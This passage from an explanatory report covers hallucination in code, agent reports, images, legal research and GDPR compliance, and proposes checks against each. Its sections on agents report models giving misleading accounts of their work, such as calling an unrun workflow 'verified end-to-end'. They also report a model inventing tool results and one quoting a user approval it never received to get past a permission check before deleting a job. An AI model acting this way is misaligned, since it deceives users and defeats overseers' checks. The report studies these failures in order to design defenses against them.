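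*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared several remedies that don't require retraining. The table shows the share of recommended Python packages that did not exist. The last column shows the results when Python's built-in modules are wrongly counted as invented because they are not in the registry.

| Method | Invented packages | If built-in modules count as invented |
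|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 32.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 19.3% | 27.4% |
| Self-refinement | 19.0% | 28.4% |
| DoLa | 32.3% | 38.9% |
| Retrieval | 11.5% | 14.3% |

Retrieval cut the rate by more than half, while DoLa, the layer-contrasting method, raised it. This makes sense if the models never learned which names exist, since DoLa can only amplify what a model has learned. The counting error would add 7.6 points to the rate measured without any remedy, which is more than greedy decoding reduces it.

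The eight models in this test included some very small ones. One of these, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, invented almost half of its packages overall. Queen and Zou found that current commercial models invent fewer names.

Even with retrieval, 11.5% of the package names were invented, because a model can ignore the retrieved information. A registry lookup after the model answers would catch all of these names, and the system could then ask for a replacement. *PackMonitor* instead intervenes while the model writes, allowing only tokens that continue a name on an approved list. This prevents the model from producing a name outside the list, but the real package it chooses in place of an invented one may not do the job.

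But once an attacker has registered a package name that a model invented, the package will pass an ordinary registry lookup. A safer system would compare names with a list of packages the organization has reviewed, or with an older copy of the registry. Using an older copy blocks names attackers registered later, but it also blocks legitimate new packages and doesn't catch malicious ones that were already there.

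### What compiling and testing miss

Compiling a program can reveal missing packages and misused functions, and tests can show that the program gives wrong results. Neither protects against a malicious package that works as described. Installing a package can also run code from it, so the damage may happen before the first test. According to Anthropic's June system card, when a user quoted a colleague's slightly wrong command, Mythos 5 was more likely than Claude Opus 4.8 to run it first and correct it afterwards, while Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation first. Running a command before checking it may be acceptable if the command is harmless, but not if it installs an unknown package.

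Tests also catch only the problems their author thought of. In one of Anthropic's examples, a program calculated statistics from 42 user records, two of which had no age, and counted the missing ages as zero. It ran without errors but gave an average age of 35.24 instead of 37.0, the average of the 40 known ages. Asked to add the median, Opus 4.8 corrected the zeros and gave instructions for undoing the change. Mythos 5 kept the zeros. Its reply described them as an existing "convention" but included a warning that they lowered both the average and the median.

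An ordinary test might miss this error. If the same model writes the program and the tests, it may make the same mistake in both. People should therefore specify the expected result for difficult cases, such as missing values, before the model writes any code.

### Agents' reports of their own work

An agent that edits files and runs commands usually ends with a report, and a busy user may read nothing else. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asked Mythos 5 to rebuild a revenue report. The model ran several checks, none of which ran the finished workflow, then described its work as "verified end-to-end". The workflow failed as soon as the user ran it.

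Anthropic found this example in a sample of 886 everyday uses by its own staff. In 16 of them (1.8%), the model reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In 41 (4.6%), it stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in three it invented details it had never observed. Claude itself searched the records for these problems, so it may have missed some.

In a separate test of honesty, Anthropic gave each model records of coding sessions with clear problems, such as failing tests or missing features, and asked it to summarize the work. Some requests were neutral, while others began by praising the work. A summary counted as dishonest if it didn't mention the failures, so the test covers omissions as well as false statements. The rates below come from Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's guide to the system card. They agree with Anthropic's description, which puts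 earlier models above 50% and Mythos 5 slightly behind Opus 4.8.

| Model | Dishonest summaries |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 6.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% |

This is a large improvement, but the percentages do not apply to ordinary work. Anthropic chose sessions in which an earlier model had misled the user, and these were shorter than sessions with similar failures in real use. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so the difference between their results probably means little.

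Anthropic's September 2026 system card for version 5.1 gives much lower rates for a stricter definition. A classifier flagged training sessions in which the final report clearly contradicted what the model had done. On tasks that the models shared, it flagged 0.46% of Sonnet 4.6's sessions and 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's. Sonnet's rate is less than a hundredth of its rate in the summary test, because the sessions were not specially chosen failures and the classifier did not count doubtful cases or omissions.

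The natural check on an agent's report is its action log, because the software that runs the agent records each command and its result. The model does not write that record from memory. A system could use the log as follows:

1. Split the report into claims about actions and results, such as "I ran the tests" and "all of them passed".
2. Find the log entry for each claim.
3. Compare the claim with the recorded result.
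4. Return unsupported claims to the agent, which must do the missing work or correct the report.

In the revenue example, step 2 would have shown that the workflow had not been run. In another case, Mythos 5 reported a security flaw after opening a test session but doing nothing in it. When the user questioned the finding, the session's empty log showed that the model had tested nothing.

A log can't show that the agent looked in the right place. While monitoring a software release, Mythos 5 searched for only one type of error, found none, and reported no sign of errors. But 77,000 errors accumulated under other names. The checker therefore also has to judge whether the evidence covers the whole claim, as with a citation that supports only half a sentence.

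The log also needs to keep the user's words separate from the agent's. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 set out to delete a running job to free computing power. This required the user's approval, and the model got past the check by quoting an approval the user had never written. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A system can prevent this failure by accepting approval only from the user's own messages, not from the agent's account of them.

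Questioning the agent afterwards also helps. Anthropic gave models tasks in which they could stumble on leaked answers. Even when told to report leaks, Mythos 5 failed to in about a quarter of the sessions where it saw one. When someone asked directly afterwards, Claude models admitted it in the vast majority of cases. All of the models were less likely to mention using leaked answers when the instructions called this "cheating", so operators should word such instructions neutrally.

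### Invented tool results and missing attachments

Agents sometimes report a result from a tool they don't have. Anthropic tested this with 500 requests to run code, read files or query databases when no tool was available. Mythos 5 invented a result 13% of the time and Opus 4.8 did so 5% of the time. In another 500 requests, which mentioned attachments or earlier conversations that did not exist, the rates were 18% for Mythos 5 and 9% for Opus 4.8. The tool requests were unusually difficult because Anthropic had selected ones on which Opus 4.6 hallucinated.

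Anthropic links these results to Mythos 5's greater tendency to attempt an answer, which also helps it answer more factual questions correctly. Operators can keep that advantage and still catch many of these errors with ordinary software. The software can check whether a tool ran and block a reply that reports output from one that didn't. It can also check for a missing attachment and prompt the user for it before the request reaches the model.

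### Descriptions of images

The same check would have prevented an error that Anthropic found in Mythos 5. A placeholder had replaced an image, but the model described the picture in detail. A tool that translates internal activations into words repeatedly labeled the description as fabricated, which suggests that the model represented it as false. (Anthropic cautions that such translations can themselves be hallucinations.)

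More often, the model has an image but mentions an object that isn't in it. A model that has learned to associate dinner tables with forks may mention a fork when the photo shows only a plate and a napkin. One proposed remedy is to run the model twice, once with the original image and once with a blurred or otherwise distorted copy. The output for the distorted copy shows what the model expects without a clear view. The method subtracts part of that expectation, using the formula for context-aware decoding with the image in place of the document. The table uses invented probabilities, two possible words and α = 1.

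| What the photo shows | Wrong word | Original image | Distorted copy | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A napkin and no fork | "fork" | 55% | 80% | 27% |
| A knife that looks like a fork | "fork" | 70% | 50% | 84% |

The method corrects the first error, which comes from the model's expectations. It makes the second error worse because the model has misread the image itself, so the clear image increases its confidence in the wrong word.

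The paper on contrastive decoding for image models discussed earlier found no real reduction in invented objects. A model's score can still improve while its hallucination gets worse. Suppose a test asks about 50 objects that are in the pictures and 50 that are not. A cautious model answers "yes" for 30 of the first group and 5 of the second, so its accuracy is 75%. If a new decoding rule makes "yes" more likely, the model may answer "yes" for 42 and 12. Its accuracy rises to 80%, but it now reports 12 absent objects instead of 5. A test of image descriptions should therefore report invented and overlooked objects separately.

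Checking each object separately is more direct. A system can list the objects in a description, crop the relevant part of the image and ask about each one without showing the model its first answer, much as Chain-of-Verification does with facts. It can also use a separate object-recognition program, though this may recognize only certain kinds of object and may not help with actions or relations such as "behind".

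### Matching the method to the task

| Task | Available check | Preferred mitigation | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Patient data, guidelines and a clinician's judgment | Answers from approved guidelines, with a clinician making the decision | A misread detail can lead to a plausible but wrong recommendation |
| Medical notes | The patient's chart | Automatic checks of numbers and statements, plus a clinician's search for omissions | Omissions, and wrong words such as "severe" |
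| Summaries | The supplied text | A support check on each sentence, followed by repair or deletion | Detector errors and missing main points |
| Package names | A registry or list of reviewed packages | Retrieval, then a lookup in the reviewed list before installation | Packages that exist but are malicious or unsuitable |
| Program behavior | Compiling, testing and running the code | A full run, with expected results that people set in advance | Cases that nobody thought to test |
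| Agents' reports | The action log | A comparison of every claim with the log before delivery | Real checks that were too narrow to support the claim |
| Image descriptions | The image itself | Confirmation that the image arrived, then separate questions about each object | Objects that the model misreads even in a clear image |

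## Legal research and drafting

A lawyer who cites a court decision can be making as many as four claims: the decision exists, it contains the words quoted from it, it supports the lawyer's point, and it is still law. A model can get any of these wrong, and each error needs a different check.

The first three examples below come from real court filings, which Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sorted by type of error in *Who Checks the Citations?* The last is an answer from Lexis+ AI, a research tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, which Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested in *Hallucination-Free?*

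| Error | Example | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist | Look up the citation and compare the case name |
| Misquoted case | A quotation about courts' power "to police themselves", which is not in the cited case, *Chambers v. NASCO* | Search the decision for the quoted words |
| Real case that does not support the point | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a rule about defamation claims that it does not discuss | Read the decision, or test whether its text implies the claim |
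| Overruled or repealed law | *Arturo D.*, a California decision, described as good law with a link to the very case that overruled it | Consult a citator, a service that records how later courts have treated a decision; for a statute, read the current version |

### What a citation lookup misses

The US case citation "995 F.2d 348" refers to page 348 of volume 995 in a particular series of published decisions. One model gave this citation for a case called *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, but the decision on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A citation lookup catches this kind of error only if it also compares the case names.

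Even a careful citation lookup catches only invented cases, because it doesn't involve reading the decision. A misquotation, a misread ruling or an overruled rule can still come with a valid citation. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it described a real case with a real citation, but another judge wrote the opinion.

A citator can miss an outdated rule when the case cited for it is still good law. An answer from Lexis+ AI gave "undue burden" as the test for abortion restrictions, though the Supreme Court abandoned that test in 2022. The answer linked to a case that no court had overturned and that the citator marked as sound. But it relied on that case's description of an older decision, which the Supreme Court had overruled. The lawyer therefore has to check the rule as well as the case cited for it.

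Filtering citations can hide an error. Magesh and colleagues repeatedly saw a tool from Westlaw, LexisNexis's main competitor, state a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out cases that the citator flags. The user then gets the outdated rule without a citation to check.

Lookups also raise false alarms because no free database of US decisions is complete. In Liu and colleagues' test documents, lookups in CourtListener, a large free collection, failed to find 132 correct citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. CourtListener also doesn't show whether a decision is still good law, so it can't serve as a citator.

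To test how well models can do the other checks, Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from appeal briefs that predate ChatGPT, and added some case summaries written by older models. GPT-5, working as an agent with search tools, found 84% of the errors. It found 95% of the misquotations and 83% of the misrepresented rulings, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free copies of decisions often lack the official page numbers. Only 41% of the passages it flagged contained a known error. For Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's coding agent, that figure was 76%, but it found only 63% of the errors.

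For every 100 errors, GPT-5 would find about 22 more than Opus and raise about 100 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if missing an error is more than about five times as bad as making an unnecessary check, which seems likely for a document going to a judge. Half of the brief excerpts in this test contained a planted error. A careful lawyer's brief would contain fewer errors, so GPT-5 would raise more extra false alarms for each extra error it found.

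### From memory to legal databases

The early evidence came from models that answered from memory. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models direct questions about randomly chosen US federal cases, from whether a case existed to what the court had decided. ChatGPT 4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. The models did better on newer and more prominent cases, and often accepted false premises in the questions.

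These figures are now out of date, and invented cases in particular have become rarer. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT's free default model and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented or had the wrong name. The rate fell to 1.2% for the best GPT-4o version in mid-2024 but rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cite more cases in each document, so there is more to check. The experiment did not include GPT-6 or its successors.

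The legal publishers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, responded to the problem by using retrieval to connect models to their own databases. Their marketing suggested that this avoided hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues tested these claims in spring 2024. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly beforehand, so that they could not choose questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong.

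- 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation.
- 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.
- 22 contained a false premise.

The researchers graded every answer by hand. They first marked it as correct, incorrect or a refusal. A single factual error made the whole answer incorrect. They then marked each correct answer as grounded if its citations supported it, misgrounded if they did not, and ungrounded if its key claims had no citations. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or ungrounded. A second grader who saw only the written rules agreed with their grades on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

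The last column of the table, calculated from the others, leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents. But when Magesh and colleagues counted only direct answers, the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4, so much of their advantage came from answering less often. The comparison may also have been slightly unfair to GPT-4, because its instructions were not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

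Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain an error. Length probably explains only part of the difference in error rates. If every word were equally likely to contain an error, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise its error rate among complete answers from 21% to about 31%, still well below Westlaw's 44%.

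The two tools also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's. Better search would do little to prevent an error like the one in which Westlaw's tool named a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, but stated the opposite of what the court had decided.

### The vendors' objections

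The first version of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main research tool. Thomson Reuters objected that Practical Law, a collection of guides and templates, was never meant for researching case law. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that the company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the Westlaw tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

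Thomson Reuters also stated that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy, which would still leave about one answer in ten inaccurate. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) reports that two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Both results could be right, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and don't present their rates as estimates for everyday use. Only the vendors know what their customers ask, and outsiders cannot check the 90% figure without the questions and grades.

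LexisNexis objected to the broad definition of hallucination and pointed out that it had since released a new version. The company promised only that its *linked* citations were free of hallucinations, meaning each link led to a real document. Magesh and colleagues answered that by this standard, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would never hallucinate.

Dahn (2024), Westlaw's head of product management, argues in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer does little damage, because a lawyer who reads the source will notice. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. Dahn is right about lawyers who read every source, but court records show that many people don't. He accepts that lawyers would have to check every answer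 even at a 1% error rate.

These objections limit what the study shows about ordinary use, but they do not support the claim that retrieval had solved the problem. Although the rates are for products from 2024, newer models with web search still made many unsupported legal claims in the HalluHard tests.

### Citing the nearest case when none fits

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested what models do when no decision supports the point a lawyer wants to make. In each of 5,314 questions, models read a passage from a judge's opinion that cites a case and were asked which of five listed rulings the case stood for. In 1,670 of the questions, Demir replaced the right ruling with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was a sixth option, "none".

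Six language models available in October 2026 still chose a ruling in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, while Claude Haiku 5.5 chose a wrong ruling 81% of the time. These were mostly small, inexpensive models on their lowest reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better.

Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when a second model, pplx-decider, chose the same one, and sent all other questions to a person. Pplx-decider is an inexpensive model from Perplexity that gives a probability for each option. This check reduced wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions, but raised unnecessary reviews, in which the right ruling was on the list, from 3.0% to 12.7%. The check is therefore worthwhile if a wrong citation does at least slightly more harm than an unnecessary review, which is almost certain when the citation could end up in court.

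### Grading a whole piece of legal work

Much legal work consists of writing long documents based on a client's files. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, introduced a test of this work developed by Harvey, a legal AI company. It has 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of practice. In one, an agent gets a short instruction and a folder of documents about the fictional sale of a company for $458 million. It has to find the contract terms that a change of ownership would trigger and write a memo on the risks. Experts wrote 57 pass-or-fail criteria for this memo, covering facts, dollar amounts, severity ratings and recommendations.

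An agent is graded as completing a task only if its work passes every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because one of the two it missed could change the terms of the deal.

This rule makes scores very low. Artificial Analysis launched its own version, with 120 private tasks, in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 led by completing 17 tasks (14.2%), according to *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). Yet it passed 93.6% of the individual criteria. If it had failed criteria at random, it would have completed a task with 57 criteria only about 2% of the time. Its failures must therefore have been concentrated in some tasks, leaving others with none.

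The launch version had no separate check for hallucinations, so a memo could meet every criterion and still contain an invented fact elsewhere. Version 1.1 adds one. According to Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, graders now compare each document with the task's source files and give no credit to work with a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Minor errors do not affect the score. The table shows selected results from early December 2026, each at the model's highest setting.

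| Model | Score | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Muse Spark 1.3 passed more criteria than Astra for Law, but it averaged more than one material hallucination per task and scored less than half as high. A lawyer who checked only whether a memo covered the right issues would have preferred Muse Spark.

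These scores are not comparable with the 14.2% from July. Besides the hallucination rule, version 1.1 has revised tasks and criteria and three new judges, so Fable 5.2's 7.2% does not mean that it is worse than Fable 5. Rankings also differ between versions of the benchmark. On Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which describes no hallucination rule, Gemini 4 Argon leads with 27.1% and GPT-6.2 Astra comes twelfth.

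The low hallucination counts also don't show whether a model cites invented or overruled cases. The check measures faithfulness to the client's files, and a model can report those accurately while getting the law wrong.

### False citations in court

Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It excludes mere allegations but includes a few decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Demir reports that the database contained 2,203 cases on October 19, 2026, including 1,264 from that year. About two thirds of the cases are from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026).

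The database cannot be used to estimate how often lawyers' use of AI leads to errors, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI and the database omits errors that no judge noticed. Some of the growth in cases may come from judges checking more carefully. In 933 of the 2,203 cases, someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support, an error that looking up whether the authority exists would not catch.

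The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), which led to the $5,000 fine mentioned earlier. Some later penalties were much larger. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports an order of more than $110,000 against two lawyers for 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations, but doesn't name the case. Appeal courts in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025) and *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026) responded to unverified citations with measures including fines, fees and referrals to the bar. Paying for a specialist tool does not excuse unverified claims. In October 2026, a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted copying legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

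Professional rules already required lawyers to work competently and to supervise those who help them, and newer rules apply these duties to citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a state court rule that requires filers to verify in their filings that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The State Bar of California has proposed a similar duty for lawyers. Under a Texas proposal, anyone who signs a filing would also have to vouch that its quotations and descriptions of rulings are not fabricated, so looking up the citations would not be enough.

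The duty to verify is hardest on people who represent themselves, because they rarely have access to a commercial citator. In Canada, a free public database covers courts throughout the country, and one tribunal there observed that a simple search is enough to check whether a case exists. Litigants still have to read the case to find out whether it supports their argument.

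## Checking compliance with a law or regulation

A compliance check starts from an organization's situation, whereas legal research usually starts from a point that a lawyer wants to support. The check ends in a decision, such as whether a company must report a data breach. Someone has to find the rules in force, match them to the facts, decide whether the facts satisfy each condition, and record the reasons, because a regulator may later ask for them.

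### Why detecting false statements is not enough

Suppose a company has leaked customer data and asks a model what it has to do. The model answers that EU law gives the company 72 hours to notify the data protection regulator. If the breach is serious, the company must also inform its customers, but the answer doesn't mention that. A detector that compares the answer with the law won't flag the omission, because nothing in the answer is false. As with medical summaries, finding the omission requires a separate list of what the answer should cover.

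Withholding a doubtful answer is also less safe than usual. Unlike someone asking a trivia question, a company that gets no answer still has a deadline to meet. If nobody follows up on "I don't know", the result is the same as if the system had wrongly answered "no". A system that abstains therefore has to pass the question to a named person while there is still time to act.

### A data breach on Tuesday at 10:00

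The 72-hour limit comes from Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In this invented case, an employee emails a spreadsheet of 1,200 customers' names and bank details to the wrong supplier on Monday evening. The privacy team learns of the mistake on Tuesday at 10:00 and asks whether the company must notify the regulator, and by when.

Legiscope, a compliance software company, recommends asking separately whether the event compromised personal data, when the company involved became reasonably certain of that, and whether a risk to people is unlikely enough to justify not notifying. The table shows how a system could work through the case.

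| Step | Result in this case | Error it prevents | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every duty that might apply | Notify the regulator, inform customers, check sector rules and contracts | Answering only the question asked | A duty missing from the list |
| Retrieve the text in force on that Tuesday | Article 33, with a 72-hour limit | Use of a repealed or proposed version | Another rule that changes its effect |
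| Split the text into conditions | The company controls the data, a breach has happened, the company is aware of it, and the exception for unlikely risk does not apply | A skipped condition | A misread condition |
| Tie each fact to a document | Customer contracts, mail log, spreadsheet, incident ticket | Invented or assumed facts | Wrong or incomplete documents |
| Compute the deadline in code | Friday at 10:00 | Arithmetic mistakes | A wrong starting time |
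| Have a qualified person judge the risk | Bank details reached an outsider, so the privacy officer decides to notify | A model's guess settling a legal judgment | The officer's own mistake, or too much trust in the model's draft |
| Verify the citations | Each quotation matches the official text and supports its sentence | Misquotations and unsupported claims | Duties that the draft never mentions |
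| Log the result and assign the work | The decision, the reasons, the version of the law and the person who will file | A forgotten deadline or an unexplained decision | A well-documented wrong decision |

The first condition matters because a company's role determines whom it must notify under Article 33. A controller, which decides why and how to use the data, has to notify the regulator. A processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf, has to notify the controller. A model that skips this condition could send the notice to the wrong recipient.

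A wrong deadline most likely comes from a wrong starting time. If the supplier had called the help desk on Monday at 19:00 to report the spreadsheet, a regulator might conclude that the company was aware of the breach from then. The deadline would then be Thursday at 19:00, 15 hours earlier. The code would add 72 hours correctly even to a wrong starting time, so the system should show the reviewer which document the starting time came from, along with any earlier messages about the incident.

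Counting the 72 hours can also be difficult. If a company learns of a breach at 10:00 on the Friday before the clocks go back in October, the 72 hours end at 9:00 on Monday. A 1971 EU regulation on time limits (No 1182/71) also excludes the hour in which the triggering event happens, which arguably moves the deadline in the Tuesday example to 11:00 on Friday. The company should work to the earlier time. It should file sooner if it can, because Article 33 requires notification "without undue delay", with 72 hours as the outer limit.

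The model can collect evidence on both sides of the risk judgment. Bank details can help a fraudster, for instance, but a supplier that the company knows well may have deleted the file unopened. A qualified person should weigh these facts, because the company has to be able to defend the result.

That person may not reach a decision in time, so the company can set an internal deadline, say Thursday at 10:00, after which it files an initial notification. Article 33 lets it supply further information in phases. Under the scoring rule used throughout this report, if a missed notification does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary one, the company should notify unless it is more than roughly 95% sure that it doesn't have to (20 ÷ 21). If it misses the 72-hour deadline, it must still notify and give reasons for the delay.

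Article 33 also requires controllers to keep this log, which must cover every personal-data breach, including those they don't report. Legiscope advises recording the answers as facts emerge, even if an early assessment later changes. This also shows what the company knew when it decided.

### Which version of the law applies

A system that searches the web for the deadline may find a proposed one instead of the current one. In November 2025, LexBlog (2025) described proposed changes to the GDPR that would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notification only when a breach is likely to result in a high risk. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarizes the same proposal. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release of October 21, 2026, announced the member states' negotiating position on the changes. As of November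 2026, no obligation had changed yet, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026).

The table compares the current rule with the Commission's proposal.

| Risk to people | Must the company notify the regulator now? | Under the proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | No | No |
| More than unlikely, but high risk not likely | Yes, within 72 hours | No |
| High risk likely | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes, within 96 hours |

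A model that applied the proposal would set the company's deadline to Saturday at 10:00, a day too late. For a breach in the middle row, its answer would wrongly exempt the company from notifying at all. A citation check would not catch either error, because the proposal is real and contains the 96-hour limit.

*5 key takeaways from the edpbs final guidelines*, a guide from the law firm Wyrick, explains that Article 34 of the current law already uses the "high risk" threshold, but to decide when a company must inform the people whose data it exposed. A model could easily confuse this article with the one on notifying the regulator, apply the wrong test, and quote the law in support.

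A shared name can also mislead. The proposal to change the GDPR is part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Another part, which amends the EU's AI Act, took effect in July 2026. A search for "Digital Omnibus in force" could therefore return an accurate article about the AI Act amendments instead of the GDPR proposal.

A legal database for such checks should store each provision's status and the dates it starts and stops applying. The system can then select the text by the date of the event before ranking passages by relevance. This would exclude the 96-hour proposal today and select the right version for an old breach if the law changes later. The selection fails if someone enters a wrong date or if the database omits any transitional rules in the new law.

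### Writing a rule as formal logic

Once the system has the right text, a model or a lawyer can translate it into a formula that a program applies the same way every time, so the model doesn't have to reason through the rule afresh for each case. *Caveat Lector* (Mik, 2024) describes a demonstration in which OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had GPT-4 calculate taxes for hypothetical taxpayers from several sections of US tax law. The calculations turned out to be wrong. Newer models are much better at such calculations, but with a program, a reviewer can also inspect the rules and run them again.

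The main part of Article 33 could become:

notify = controller AND breach AND aware AND NOT (risk is unlikely)

The translation itself can go wrong. "Unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk" is awkward to read, and a model might simplify it to "if the breach is likely to result in a risk":

notify = controller AND breach AND aware AND (risk is likely)

The formulas look similar but give different results in two situations. The table assumes that the first three conditions hold and that the program treats as false anything nobody has established.

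| Assessment of the risk | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | Do not notify | Do not notify |
| Possible, but neither likely nor unlikely | Notify | Do not notify |
| Likely | Notify | Notify |
| Nobody has assessed it yet | Notify | Do not notify |

The last row is the most dangerous. The first formula makes notifying the default unless someone establishes that the exception applies. Under the second, the company doesn't notify until someone establishes a risk, so a delay in the assessment makes it miss the deadline. A program using the second formula would run without errors and always give the same answer for the same facts, which could make it look trustworthy.

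Other mistakes come from leaving words out. If the formula contains the 72 hours but omits "without undue delay", the program will treat Friday at 10:00 as the target. If the formula ends the duty after 72 hours, the program will not prompt a late notification with reasons for the delay.

A lawyer can catch many translation errors by writing test cases before seeing the formula, including one for each row of the table. A team can also have the rule translated twice and use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical conditions, to look for facts on which the versions disagree. For the two formulas above, the solver would find the "possible" case, and a lawyer would decide which result is right. If both translations contain the same mistake, the solver finds no disagreement, so the lawyer's test cases are still needed.

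Logic also can't determine whether a risk is unlikely. The program takes that judgment as an input and shows what follows from it.

### Five designs for a consumer-law chatbot

Most people with a legal problem have no privacy team to run such a procedure, and many will ask a chatbot instead. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of reducing hallucinations in a chatbot that helps consumers in India with complaints. All five used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and retrieved four passages from a collection of legal documents for each reply.

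- The basic version rewrites the user's question so that it makes sense on its own, then answers from the passages.
- The prompted version adds instructions to stay within the passages and avoid speculation.
- EditorBot has the model review and correct the prompted version's draft.
- FactChecker splits that draft into claims, checks each one against retrieved evidence and rewrites the answer.
- AgentBot divides the work among four roles (receptionist, paralegal, lawyer and drafter).

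The researchers first built a detector, also called HalluDetect. Legal experts held 115 conversations with the basic chatbot, averaging about seven turns each, and marked the hallucinations. To compare the designs, the researchers had a model play the user, starting from summaries of 30 of those conversations, and counted the hallucinations the detector found.

| Design | Model calls per reply | Hallucinations per turn | Conversations with a hallucination |
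|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | 0.82 | 60% |
| Prompted | 2 | 0.77 | 63% |
| EditorBot | 3 | 0.45 | 57% |
| FactChecker | 4 | 0.59 | 50% |
| AgentBot | 3 | 0.42 | 47% |

AgentBot had about half as many hallucinations per turn as the basic version, but it needed three model calls per reply instead of two, and its conversations were the longest and varied most in length. EditorBot came close with the same number of calls and had more concise, consistent conversations, so a single review of the draft may provide most of the benefit. Instructions alone did little, and when Anaokar and colleagues averaged the hallucination rates of individual conversations, the prompted version did worse than the basic one (0.89 against 0.79).

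The ranking is uncertain. The percentages in the last column represent 14 conversations out of 30 for AgentBot and 18 for the basic version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The detector also makes many mistakes. Using Llama 3.1, it found 81% of the hallucinations in the experts' conversations, but only 55% of the passages it flagged were real hallucinations. For example, it missed a false address for an Air India office and flagged an email address that the user had supplied. The researchers measured this accuracy only on the basic chatbot, so the detector may flag passages more or less readily with the other designs.

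Running the detector also adds a lot of computation, because it processes about 2.5 times as many tokens as the basic chatbot uses for the conversation. That is acceptable for auditing a sample of conversations afterwards, but probably too slow for checking every reply before a consumer sees it.

More importantly for compliance, the comparison counts only what the chatbot got wrong, so a chatbot that never mentioned the time limit for filing a complaint would lose no points. Even the best design hallucinated about twice in every five turns by the detector's count, which is too often for someone deciding whether to go to court.

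### Signals from inside the model

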